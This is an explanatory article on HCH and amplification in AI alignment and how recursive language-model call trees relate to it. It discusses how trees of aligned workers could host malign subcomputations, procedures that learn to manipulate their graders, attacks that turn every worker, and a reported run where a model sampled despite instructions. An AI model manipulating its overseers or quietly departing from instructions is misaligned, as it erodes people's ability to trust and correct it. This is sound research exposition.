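# Recursive task decomposition with language models as a test of HCH

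## What HCH is and why people doubt it would stay safe

HCH is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. It stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and both the name and the process are recursive. A person receives a question and may put further questions to a machine, which answers exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out the idea in January 2016. He thought it was the best way then available to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

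Nobody can build HCH, because it needs an unlimited supply of copies of one human being. It matters as the ideal end point of a proposed method for training AI systems. Since 2023 it has also had a rough, finite counterpart in the call tree, the structure that forms when one call to a language model starts others, which may start more. Both depend on factored cognition, the hope that workers who each see very little can together solve a hard task once someone has split it into small, mostly independent parts. The main doubt about HCH is whether the tree as a whole would act in keeping with its workers' good intentions.

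### Two levels of the tree

Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking, uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Suppose the person answering is called Hugh and has fifteen minutes. Hugh could ask the machine for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. Each question goes to a fresh copy of Hugh, who sees only that question. The copy with 300 × 5019 may still find it too much, and ask for 300 × 5000 and 300 × 19. Two more copies, who never see the original question, do these in their heads and return 1,500,000 and 5,700. The copy that asked adds them and returns 1,505,700. The other two branches return 250,950 and 5,019, and the first Hugh adds the three results to get 1,761,669.

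The process ends only because Hugh answers whatever he can and otherwise asks something smaller. If he passed every question on unchanged, the tower of Hughs would go up forever and no one would answer anything. The definition "the machine answers as Hugh would with the machine" also works like an equation, and it may have several solutions when the questions do not shrink. In one unpleasant solution, the machine returns a message so persuasive that any Hugh who reads it returns the same message. This satisfies the definition, so ruling it out takes a separate argument.

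If each person in such a tree has one day and can ask ten questions, a tree with ten levels provides about 1.1 billion days of work. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one commenter estimated that this is roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the workers can also pass each other references to data. The commenter conceded that most people are less optimistic.

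### The limit of amplification

Amplification means making a weaker reasoner more capable by letting it delegate to many copies of itself. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. Developers would then train M to imitate Amp(M). As M improves, the human with M's help improves as well, so the target keeps moving up. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives the loop as two lines of pseudocode that repeat without end:

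B ← Amplify(H, A)
A ← Distill(B)

Distilling here means training one fast model to reproduce what the slow combination of human and helpers did.

Each round adds a level to the tree. A model that imitates the unaided human approximates a tree of one level. The next model imitates a human who can consult the first, approximating a tree of two levels, and so on. If the imitation were perfect and the loop ran forever, M would satisfy M = Amp(M), the equation that defines HCH. Hubinger notes that this would require infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

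The safety argument for this kind of training therefore depends on HCH. In the limit the system contains only humans, so if a tree of humans is safe, the system that training approaches is safe too. The usefulness of the training depends on how well tasks can be split. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) states that people must be able to safely break a complex task into problems that weak AIs can solve independently. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) considers it likely that the loop could begin without much human oversight. That would make it cheaper, but the safety argument could no longer assume that the workers are people.

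### Weak and strong HCH

In weak HCH, a copy answers one question and is then gone. In strong HCH, the copy stays available for follow-up messages from the person who consulted it. Messages may also contain pointers, which are references to data or to another copy that a worker can pass on without opening. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an account of Christiano's views that he endorsed as reasonable, most people mean the weak version by "HCH", while Christiano means the strong one.

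Pointers let workers handle inputs too large for any one of them to read. Without pointers, messages must spell out everything a worker is to deal with. Ought observes that a group working this way cannot even sort a list of a million items, because the first worker cannot read the whole list in fifteen minutes. With pointers, a worker can read the first few sentences of a book and pass on the rest unread. Weak HCH is also wasteful, because its branches cannot see each other and may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

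But the strong version lets Hugh avoid splitting the problem at all. If the copy or model he consults is already more capable than he is, he can give it the entire problem and keep prompting it until it finishes. The result is one powerful system thinking for a long time, so the argument that every step is small enough for a sensible person to judge no longer applies.

### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

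In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, wrote out his objections to Christiano's approach, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky started from a premise he expected both of them to accept, that aligned parts do not automatically make an aligned whole. He used an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which an English speaker sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, producing fluent Chinese without understanding any of it. Searle used the example to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky instead supposed that the room as a whole does understand Chinese. The person inside still has no influence on what it says, so if the room orders dinner, the order will not reflect that person's taste in food. People's good intentions can affect only what they understand, so when an aggregate understands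 something its members do not, it may not inherit their alignment.

This was close to the actual proposal. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano had described to him a system of people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He also asked how workers who know arithmetic in the morning and can get as far as algebra by the evening could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that depends on second derivatives. None of them could grasp it in a day. If the system invented it anyway, he argued, the workers must be carrying out the steps of an algorithm they do not understand, and the aims that matter are then the algorithm's.

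Christiano wrote that unalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens" but results from specific optimisation pressures inside a system. Optimisation here means searching among many possibilities and keeping whatever does well by some measure. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any, and repeat. He did not defend the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole, and he granted that aligned agents could still end up implementing unaligned optimisation together, which would put everyone "back to square one". He thought the remaining disagreement was about whether cognitive work decomposes, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple, concrete tasks.

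The two positions are closer than they sound. Yudkowsky's example shows that we can't assume the whole system inherits the alignment of its workers. Christiano names a narrower condition under which it might. Neither gives a worker who sees only a tiny part of the task a way to tell whether that condition holds, that is, whether the message they are handling belongs to harmless bookkeeping or to a search heading toward a bad result.

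Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about the workers. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as the person, but he thought exact imitation was more demanding than superhuman skill. To imitate a pocket calculator, for example, a human needs all of the calculator's abilities on top of their own. Christiano agreed that his approach could not rely on perfect imitation and would need other safeguards. This matters a lot for any comparison with language models, because no one has trained them to be faithful copies of one prudent person.

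### Security amplification

In a tree of copies, every copy has the same human weak spots. Christiano discusses this problem in *Universality and security amplification*. A large enough group can tolerate one copy of him in a million turning against the project on a whim, and he calls the problem of arranging this "reliability amplification". Extra copies don't help against a clever argument that would turn him every time, because every copy that reads it will turn. He calls such an input an "attack". "Security amplification" is the problem of combining corrigible agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. "Corrigible" here roughly means honest and cooperative towards the person the agent is talking to.

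His proposed route is to make sure that no worker reads anything complicated enough to be an attack. Let k be some measure of a question's complexity, k⁰ the complexity of the simplest questions, which nobody can split further, and kᴬ the complexity of the simplest attack on an individual. He hopes that kᴬ > k⁰. If so, the group can break every input of complexity kᴬ or more into pieces below kᴬ, which are safe by definition. A group whose members are themselves groups should be harder still to attack.

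To make "complexity" less vague, Christiano imagines picking questions at random by any strategy that is not actively malicious. If μ(Q) is the chance of arriving at question Q, its complexity is k(Q) = −log μ(Q), so a question is simple if it comes up often. Half the time, he stipulates, the strategy is to think of a random question and take one of the N subquestions that arise in answering it. It follows that

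μ(Q′) > Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the sum runs over all the questions Qᵢ that would lead someone to ask Q′. "When did this happen?" could arise from asking whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it followed from the Spanish flu, or from a great many other questions. It is therefore simpler than its parent, provided the parent contributes no more than 1/2N of that sum. With N = 16 the limit is 1/32, which means that each subquestion has to throw away about five bits of information about the question it came from.

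In this scheme, a subquestion is safer the less the worker reading it can guess about its purpose. But that same ignorance makes it harder for the worker to notice when an answer will do harm.

Christiano also estimated how much testing could establish. One person inventing a question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce two million. Deliberately searching for attacks might find them ten to a thousand times as often. He therefore thought it feasible to check whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and fairly unsafe relying on 10³⁰, but did not know where between them it would become unsafe. These are one researcher's intuitions about a careful, well-briefed human, and he expected someone to find a better definition of complexity than his.

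The method also makes the system less capable, because some skills can't be broken into smaller tasks. A translator often can't explain how they know the right phrase, and under this scheme no translator would see a whole sentence. Christiano writes that after enough rounds, the system may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary.

### Small questions can run any program

The strongest objection to security amplification is that simple, harmless questions can be combined to carry out any computation. Hubinger proved a result of this kind for weak HCH in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. The proof uses a Turing machine, the standard minimal model of a computer, with a tape of symbols, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write, where to move and which state to enter next.

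No worker needs to see the tape. A worker asked "After step i, what state is the machine in, and what symbol is under the head?" asks three questions about step i − 1: what the state and the symbol under the head were, what symbol was to the left, and what symbol was to the right. The worker then looks up the answer in the rule table. Workers handle questions about cells further away in the same way, by asking about the step before, and the answers at step 0 are fixed in advance. The person at the top asks only about the final step and reports whether the machine accepted. Because workers write step numbers in ordinary digits, they can number the steps of a 2¹⁰⁰-step run with at most 31 digits. Short questions with short answers are therefore enough for computations whose length is exponential in the size of the problem, a class called EXP. In strong HCH, where the tape is stored behind pointers,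 the workers can decide anything that a program which always halts can decide.

Nobody could run the weak version literally, because the number of questions multiplies with every step back. But the proof shows that, in an ideal tree, limiting what each worker reads places almost no limit on what the group can compute.

One critic who answered Christiano's call for objections argued that an attacker could compromise the group without corrupting any individual worker. The attacker only needs an input that leads the workers, through steps that each look proper, to execute the attacker's program. The critic compared this to return-oriented programming, in which intruders take over a computer by stringing together fragments of legitimate code already on it. Limiting what each worker sees may even make the problem worse, a point the critic credited to William Saunders, because workers who see less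 are less likely to spot a bad input. The scheme might then protect each worker while making the whole system less secure.

### How a malign subcomputation could arise

A malign subcomputation is a process inside a larger computation that pursues aims opposed to those of the computation's user. It can arise without an outside attacker. For example, someone might ask a tree for a far better battery when no worker knows how to design one. A worker suggests generating many problem-solving procedures, scoring them on old problems and keeping the best. Other workers generate, score and recombine procedures, each doing their step correctly. After enough rounds, the remaining procedures are so long that no one has read any of them in full. One may score well because it predicts what its graders like to see, and it may be aiming at something other than batteries. The workers keep executing it because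 each worker's part looks routine. Yudkowsky described a version of this in which the workers together become a genetic algorithm that maximises their approval, and he expected it to learn to manipulate them. Hubinger has the same danger in mind when he hopes that all the optimisation in HCH will come from the humans and none from "memetic selection", the survival of whichever ideas spread best.

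Christiano had listed two ways corrigible agents could form an incorrigible whole. One is selection among patterns that spread through the group. The other needs only ordinary questions, with no long search or strange procedures. A worker asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Neither question would alarm anyone, but together they set the tree to maximising a fixed description, which may be wrong, and leave the user no obvious way to correct it.

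He was fairly hopeful about the first route, since security and reliability amplification can act on groups as well as individuals. He was less hopeful about the second. Workers would need more than good sense to prevent it, because they would have to know which kinds of optimisation to avoid, and he thought that required theoretical progress that no one had yet made. Ought suggests a partial remedy, a command that turns the entire tree into a data structure so that workers can inspect it for failures that no one sees locally. But workers who can each see only a small part of it would have to do the inspecting. If they could reason well about a huge computation, they would already have solved much of the original problem.

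Universality proves that a tree can host a malign subcomputation, but not that sensible workers would end up running one. The staff of a large company could also execute any program with pencil and paper, and they don't usually do so by accident. The argument from universality is stronger for tasks that no worker can understand, because following procedures on trust may then be the only way to make progress.

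### Matching HCH to a language-model call tree

Much of HCH has a counterpart in software now in use. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes code to examine a long prompt, and that code can call a model again on pieces of the prompt.

| HCH | The system of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The person who receives the question | The root, the call that receives the user's task and returns the final answer |
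| Copies of that person | Sub-calls, often to a smaller model (GPT-5-mini under a GPT-5 root) |
| Unlimited levels of consultation | A maximum recursion depth, from 0 to 3 in the experiments |
| A question to a copy | The handoff, a prompt that the parent's code assembles |
| A copy's answer | Text that the parent's code can store in a variable |
| Pointers, in strong HCH | Variables that hold the user's prompt and intermediate results, which a call can manipulate without reading them in full |
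| The worker's fifteen minutes or one day | The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once |

The system mixes the two versions of HCH. A sub-call takes one prompt and returns one answer, as in weak HCH, but variables serve as pointers, as in strong HCH. The system is universal because the calls write Python. The second row is the loosest match, since the workers are language models, and when a tree goes wrong the cause may be the models rather than the tree.

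Experiments on such trees can test assumptions that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about, though they cannot show that HCH is aligned. Can a model split a hard task into pieces that workers with little context can do? Does the user's intent survive when every handoff loses some of the context? Do mistakes in the sub-calls stay bounded as results pass up to the root, or do they accumulate? Does a large tree ever begin to steer towards an outcome that neither the user's task nor any single call accounts for?

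## How a recursive language-model system runs

Zhang and colleagues' recursive language model stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python programming environment. The root model receives only the prompt's length, its opening characters and instructions for reading parts of it. It has to write code to find out more. An ordinary system puts the whole prompt in the model's context window, which leaves less room for the model's own work.

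### The algorithm

The procedure is a loop:

1. Store the prompt in a variable, and add a function that starts a sub-call on any text the code passes to it.
2. Start the root's history with the description of the prompt.
3. Send the root its history. The root replies with a piece of code.
4. Run the code. It may search the prompt, cut it up, start sub-calls on the pieces and keep their answers in new variables.
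5. Add the code to the history, along with the length and first few characters of anything the code printed.
6. If the code has set a variable called Final, return its contents to the user. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

Step 5 returns only the start of whatever the root prints, so the root can't fill its context window by printing the entire prompt. It has to leave long texts in variables and use sub-calls to read them. The same step limits how long the loop can run. If the window holds K tokens (the word fragments that models process) and each turn adds c tokens, the root has at most K/c turns. GPT-5's window holds 272,000 tokens, so at 2,000 tokens a turn the root would have at most 136 turns. Each turn can start any number of sub-calls.

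The recursion depth determines what a sub-call can do. At depth 0, the root has the variable and the code but no sub-calls. At depth 1, the default, a sub-call is a plain request to a model that takes text and returns text. At depth 2 or more, the root can also start a sub-call that has its own programming environment and runs the whole loop again on its piece of text. If a call at the lowest permitted level tries to start this kind of sub-call, it gets a plain one instead.

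### Labelling 3,182 questions

In one published run, the input was a list of 3,182 general-knowledge questions, one per line, such as "What is a tonne?" Each question belonged to one of six categories, but the list did not include the labels. The user asked the model whether "description and abstract concept" was more or less common than "numeric value", and told it not to estimate. Ordinary code can count labels, but assigning them requires understanding each question.

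The root was Qwen3-Coder, a large open-weight model. It printed the opening of the text, split it at the line breaks and looked at the first ten lines. It then wrote functions that prompted a sub-call to categorize questions. After testing these functions, it ran a loop that sent each batch of thirty questions to a sub-call and kept count of the two labels. If a batch failed, the loop sent its questions one by one. This stage used 382 sub-calls. The root compared the counts and answered "less common than", which was correct. The whole run cost 38 cents.

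The counting loop that Zhang and colleagues reproduce stops after roughly the first thousand questions, so the answer seems to rest on a sample, even though the user had ruled out sampling. None of the sub-calls could have detected this, because each one had only its own questions to label.

GPT-5 typically makes about ten sub-calls on a task like this one, while Qwen3-Coder makes hundreds or thousands. Zhang and colleagues had to warn Qwen3-Coder in its instructions to put as much text as reasonably possible into each call. Sometimes code does nearly all the searching. To find the winner of a local beauty pageant in 1,000 documents, GPT-5 ran a keyword search, had one sub-call read a promising document, and used two more to check the answer.

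The last step can also go wrong. In another run, Qwen3-Coder used sub-calls to build what looked like the right answer and stored it in a variable. It then repeated the work five times and finally wrote out a different answer, which was wrong.

### Why code can start thousands of calls

Many older systems also let a model delegate, but the model has to write out every request, so the length of its output limits how many it can make. A model that can put requests in a loop writes the same amount whether the loop runs ten times or ten thousand.

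The difference is greatest when a task concerns pairs. One of the test inputs has 787 questions, which make 309,291 pairs. At twenty tokens a request, writing out a separate request for every pair would take about 6.2 million tokens, more than twenty times what fits in GPT-5's context window. Two nested loops would start the same calls in a few lines of code. In the published run on that input, the root needed far fewer calls, because sub-calls labelled the questions in batches and ordinary code formed the pairs. Zhang and colleagues say more generally that the number of sub-calls can grow with the length of the prompt, or even with its square.

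The system's answer can also be longer than the model's context window, because code can join thousands of stored results into one variable and return it. A model that writes out its final answer directly can't exceed that window.

Making sub-calls in a loop weakens the comparison with HCH. Hugh, the person in the earlier example, thinks about each question before he asks it. In a loop, one template produces all the handoffs, and the root may never read any of them individually. Anything the template leaves out is missing from every sub-call.

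### Sub-calls with their own tools

A harness is the software that turns a language model into an agent by giving it files, tools and a way to run commands. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives every sub-call its own full harness. A sub-call can read and write files, run programs, search the web and make a plan before it starts. It can also start further sub-calls with the same abilities.

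The parent requests each sub-call separately for up to five items, and for more than five it writes a script that starts them all in parallel. Hosting services limit how many tool requests a model can make in one turn, but the limit does not apply to a script, which can start thousands of sub-calls. The sub-calls have no access to the parent's context or to each other's. They write their results to a shared file, and the parent receives only what the script prints at the end.

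Lumer and colleagues tested this on 199 questions from OOLONG, the source of the labelling task. With GPT-5 in every role, the system scored 81.36%, against 71.75% for a single coding agent and 64.38% for a recursive language model in an earlier group's measurements. They credit the harness for the gain, but they did not vary the recursion depth, so the result does not show that recursion beyond the first level helped. Their published standing instructions for sub-calls describe files and shell commands but do not mention starting further sub-calls, so many of these trees may have had only one level below the root.

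Two systems from 2024 had already let models decide when to delegate. *ReDel* (Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2024) gave a root agent a tool for starting another agent with written instructions. The new agent could do the work itself or break it up and delegate again. In most multi-agent systems of the time, a person decided beforehand how to divide the work.

*THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) builds delegation into text generation. A model writes until it produces a marker meaning that it needs a result. The software then pauses it and starts a child thread, which begins with the parent's last line and a set of worked examples that every thread shares. The child can pause and start children too. When it finishes, the software copies only the contents of its closing print statement into the parent's text, and the parent continues from there. In one example, the task is to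 clean a bowl in a simulated house and put it on the countertop. The main thread delegates finding the bowl to a child, which delegates searching the places it might be. None of the searching appears in the main thread's text. In both THREAD and ReDel, the model must write out each request, so neither can spread work over thousands of lines as a loop can.

Delegation from code has since reached commercial products. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a feature in which Claude writes scripts that run tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* recommends the feature for jobs such as codebase audits and large migrations.

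Giving every subtask to a new agent can be wasteful. In *Spine*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined an agent that was updating Nushell, a command-line program, with the help of child agents. In one stage, the parent tried fourteen times to create a child, hit the limit on parallel agents three times, and made twelve requests to wait for results. In their system, a single agent works through the nested subtasks itself, and the software replaces the details of each finished subtask with its result. On a benchmark of 98 software milestones, the single agent completed 19, while recursive delegation completed 17, and it cost 73.7% less. Nested subtasks therefore do not always need separate agents. The single agent can also still see the context of the unfinished parent task, which a copy in HCH cannot.

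### Tree search

Some systems that look like call trees compare alternative steps rather than divide up the work. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes several first moves, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The model then judges whether each set of remaining numbers can still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The software keeps the five best candidates and asks the model for next moves from those. The model can continue from 4, 4 and 10 with 10 − 4 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24. GPT-4 solved 74% of the games this way, compared with 4% when it reasoned in a single chain.

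Each branch of a tree search is a different attempt at the entire problem, so the search needs only one branch to succeed and discards the rest. When Hugh splits 351 × 5019 into three products, he needs all three answers because he adds them together. A wrong branch is therefore much less harmful than a wrong sub-call in a multiplication, provided the ratings are accurate enough to separate good branches from bad.

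Later systems search over complete answers. In *Wider or Deeper?* (2025), each node of the search tree holds a complete answer from the model, and the algorithm repeatedly chooses between generating a new answer and improving an existing one. The goal is to find the answer with the highest score.

Both methods generate many candidates and keep whatever scores well, which is optimisation in the sense Christiano had in mind. This matters for the safety of HCH because a call tree that contains such a search has a source of optimisation that simple division of labour lacks. There is little risk with a puzzle like the Game of 24, since anyone can check whether the result is 24. But if the score is a model's judgement of a long plan, the search may favour plans that merely look good to that model.

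### Pipelines that people design in advance

A system can also recurse without letting the model decide how. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, object that code written by a model may crash, start too many calls or never finish. Their system, λ-RLM, uses a small library of operations that its developers wrote and checked beforehand, such as splitting a text, applying a step to every piece and combining the results. A planning program chooses the number and size of the pieces, and the language model works only on the smallest ones.

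The shape of the tree then follows from the length of the input. If n is that length, k the number of pieces at each split and τ the largest piece the model may receive, the depth is

d = ⌈log_k(n/τ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a text has 128,000 tokens, each split makes four pieces, and τ is 8,000. The first split gives pieces of 32,000 tokens and the second gives pieces of 8,000, so the tree has two levels of splitting and sixteen pieces at the bottom. Roy and colleagues prove that the process always ends as long as every split makes the pieces smaller. Across nine models and four kinds of task, their system was more accurate than a recursive language model in 29 of 36 comparisons.

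A fixed way of dividing tasks works well for long documents, which are easy to cut into similar pieces. But the model cannot invent a new way to divide an unusual task.

*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes Lossless Context Management, a system that leaves the model a little more freedom. With one tool request, the model can apply a prompt of its own to every item in a file. The software runs the loop, making sixteen calls at a time by default, checks that each answer has the right format, and retries those that don't. The model still decides what to ask about each item, but it no longer has to write a reliable loop.

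### Making the recursion stop

HCH gives an answer only if the questions get smaller as they are passed down, and language models do not always make them smaller. In their logs, Zhu and colleagues found agents that did no work and passed on the task they had received. Often an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked the right tools and assumed that its child agent would have them. The child did the same, and the chain grew until it hit a depth limit or ran out of time. Judging by the shape of the trees, this happened in about 45% of GPT-4o's runs on a set of web tasks, but in only 0.5% of its runs on travel planning. The software already stopped agents from delegating instructions identical to their own, but that check does not catch reworded copies.

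The simplest remedy is to cap the depth. Zhang and colleagues found that the best cap depended on the model and the task. Lumer and colleagues use a default cap of 3. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code allows three layers of nesting and, by default, up to twenty subagents at once.

A cap on recursion depth does not limit how many sub-calls each call can start. If every call may start 100 others, the three levels below the root can hold 1,010,100 calls in total. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a small reproduction of the work on recursive language models, found that even at depth 2, models started endless sub-calls, and some runs took up to 545.5 seconds per question. It recommends better stopping mechanisms inside the programming environment.

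Capping recursion depth also limits what a system can solve in theory. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) studies models that call themselves and have limited context at each level. With deep recursion and a context that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, such models can solve problems that take exponential time, much as Hubinger proved for weak HCH. If the depth is fixed, they can do no more than a single model that periodically summarises its context. The result doesn't carry over directly to systems that also keep data in Python variables, but it suggests that a tree with three levels may lack much of the power that made HCH interesting.

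Budgets limit the total work more directly. In *L3M* (2026), a parent lends each child part of its own "fuel", and the software rejects any loan larger than what the parent has left. When a child finishes, its loan goes back to the parent. The system also checks permissions, so a parent cannot give a new child rights that the parent lacks. A budget ensures that a runaway chain ends, though the user may have paid for it without getting a result.

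Ehrlich and Blackman try to prevent runaway delegation. Before a sub-call in their system can delegate, it must describe the part of the work it will hand over and the part it will keep. If it would keep nothing, the software rejects the request and instructs the sub-call to do the work itself. They argue that responsibility shrinks at every level, so the recursion must end even without a depth cap, and they saw no runaway delegation in their tests.

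The rule comes closer than a cap to what HCH requires, but its guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Roy and colleagues can prove that their recursion ends because a program can measure the length of a text. The size of a responsibility is harder to measure, and the evidence for it here is the sub-call's own description. A sub-call could describe its responsibility as "review the result" and hand over everything else. The rule also exempts the root and any agent that splits its work into parallel tasks. The rule itself doesn't prevent those tasks from splitting again and again.

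### Which designs most resemble HCH

In HCH, the person who receives a question decides how to split it, and everyone they consult can do the same. ReDel, THREAD and Recursive Agent Harnesses all have this property. THREAD is probably the closest to weak HCH, since every thread runs the same model with the same examples, starts with very little of its parent's text and returns only a short result. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a similar arrangement in a more formal setting, where the running call can read only its own part of a stack of texts and returns only its answer. Developers could make ReDel more like strong HCH by adding a way for parents to ask existing children follow-up questions.

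Recursive Agent Harnesses follow the same rule as HCH for who may delegate, but a sub-call with a harness can change files or run commands as well as answer questions. The result it returns to its parent may not show these actions. In HCH, copies affect each other only through messages.

Zhang and colleagues' system has pointers, which strong HCH needs, but at its default depth the sub-calls cannot make sub-calls of their own. This makes it a two-level tree, like a person who can consult copies of themselves when those copies have no one to consult. Deeper settings bring the system closer to HCH.

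Tree of Thoughts is a poor match for HCH because its branches are alternative attempts at the same problem. λ-RLM divides the work among calls with limited context, so it can test whether working on small pieces is enough to solve a task that someone already knows how to split. It cannot test whether the workers would find the split themselves, which HCH requires at every level.

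## Finding a good way to split a task

The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can solve any task by breaking it into smaller tasks, and breaking those up in turn, until one person can do each of the smallest ones. Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives the example of someone who has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer "What does a field theory look like in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken?" A newcomer to physics can't learn enough in that time. Suppose they are at the top of a tree like Hugh's, in which everyone can consult 100 copies of themselves. Ought wants to know which tasks the tree still couldn't solve, however many levels it had.

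The newcomer has to decide what to ask the 100 copies. "What is a field theory?" is an obvious first question, but to plan the rest, they would need some idea of what an answer looks like, which they lack. The hypothesis therefore claims both that a good split exists and that the workers in the tree can find it.

### The decomposition oracle

A formal version of the hypothesis makes the difference clear. An explanation of a statement s is a list of other statements s₁, …, sₙ together with the claim that

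(s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ) implies s.

Each statement in the list can have its own explanation, so the explanations form a tree. A good split exists if some tree for the correct answer ends in statements that a person can check.

This is enough for an idealised form of debate, another proposed method for supervising AI. One AI gives an answer and an explanation, a second AI picks a statement to challenge, and the first explains that statement further, until a human judge can check what is left. If both AIs play perfectly, the honest answer wins whenever a good tree exists, because the debaters find it. HCH has no debaters, so Hugh and his copies have to come up with every explanation themselves.

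The statement "8,051 is not prime" has a very short explanation, 83 × 97 = 8,051, which Hugh can check in a minute. If he has to find the factors himself by trying the primes in order, he reaches 83 on the twenty-third try. For a two-hundred-digit number, a group that can split up a multiplication can still check the factors routinely, but finding them may be hopeless.

If every copy of Hugh could consult a "decomposition oracle", an imaginary device that always supplies the right split, HCH would need only the first claim to be true and would be about as powerful as ideal debate. Without the oracle, the second claim must be true as well.

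An unlimited tree could do without the oracle by trying every possible split. One objection is the amount of computation this takes. If a two-hundred-digit number is the product of two primes of a hundred digits each, trial division could involve around 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, far too many even for a tree of 10³⁰ copies. The tree also has to recognise a good split when it finds one. This is easy with factors, since anyone can multiply them to check. With a research plan, the tree would have to score the candidates and keep the best, which is the kind of search Christiano hoped to exclude.

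People usually get better at splitting problems by learning. After a year in a field, they have new concepts and divide its problems differently. A copy of Hugh who starts from scratch and stops after fifteen minutes can't do this. The tree as a whole would have to learn instead, for example by passing notes to later copies, and it is unclear how well that would work.

### Ought's experiments with people

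Ought tried to test the hypothesis with people before language models could do the work. In late 2018, it ran seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten people worked through a tree of subquestions. Most of the sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants saw one small workspace at a time and generally had 90 seconds for each. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one or two hours, so it finished only a few.

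Ought believed the participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. It also suspected that the 90-second limit caused needless panic and that capping each workspace at about 400 characters of input and output would work better. It judged that factored cognition looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the experiments had probably not yet reached the hardest part.

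The better-known experiment is a relay that Ben Goldhaber ran for Ought from September to November 2018 and wrote up with Owain Evans in 2020. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need mathematical insight and a working program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write some code. Each subsequent player continued the notes and code for another ten minutes, until someone computed the right answer.

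The 103 programmers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, which is at least 32 problems in 48 hours. The comparison is unfair to the relay, though, because players were spread thinly across the problems, 15 of which never had a chain of more than five people. Ought also noted that some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either.

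The relay went best when someone had already found a good piece to hand over. One player recalled a problem about primes where the clear next step was to write a fast primality test, which took about ten minutes and required no understanding of the rest. On other problems, the same player opened a ten-page document with no obvious next step and spent the whole turn reading. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a one-line bug remained at the end because nobody could track it down in ten minutes.

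Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working normally. They could not tell whether the cause was the puzzles, the teams or the software, and they thought players might improve with practice. The relay was also a chain rather than a tree, so it is weak evidence for or against HCH. It does show that people who are good at solving a kind of problem aren't necessarily good at dividing it up for strangers.

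### Wentworth's case against factorization

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the approach fails for a more general reason. He agrees that many tasks split well, as assembly lines and competitive markets with interchangeable products show. But a safety plan that relies on factorization has to split every problem that comes up, including all the subproblems, so it fails if there is even one that no human can split. He is more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world.

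For factorization to count, he also requires the group to succeed without anyone doing a large share of the work. Matching what one person can do in a month is not enough, because a hundred people can always do that in the same time by letting one of them do it.

Wentworth supports his pessimism by pointing out that human organisations struggle to coordinate many people on one problem. Wei Dai, another researcher, objected that this may not apply to HCH. In economic theory, much of the waste in organisations comes from people wanting different things, while copies of one person want the same thing and work for free. Wentworth answered that the start-ups he had worked at, with about twenty people who basically shared the same goals, still had plenty of coordination problems. Even people with identical goals need to find out which work is valuable and who made mistakes. I think this answer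 shows that shared goals are not enough to prevent coordination problems, but twenty employees with limited time are very different from an unlimited supply of free copies.

Defenders of HCH similarly argue that the failure of a small experiment is little evidence about what a much larger tree could do. A tree in which everyone consults two copies, 99 levels deep, contains about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or 10³⁰. With perfect imitation, training could approximate it in 99 rounds. Reasoning on that scale need not look like anything a person does, and methods that seem too wasteful for a team of ten could become practical. Nobody should expect a few dozen volunteers who haven't read a textbook to solve its hardest exercise, though it would be strong evidence for the hypothesis if they did.

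The reply is correct about what small trials can refute, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to test, since any failure could be due to the tree being too small. If the large tree succeeds by running huge brute-force searches, the argument that it is capable also weakens the argument that it is safe.

### Hints for GPT-5.2

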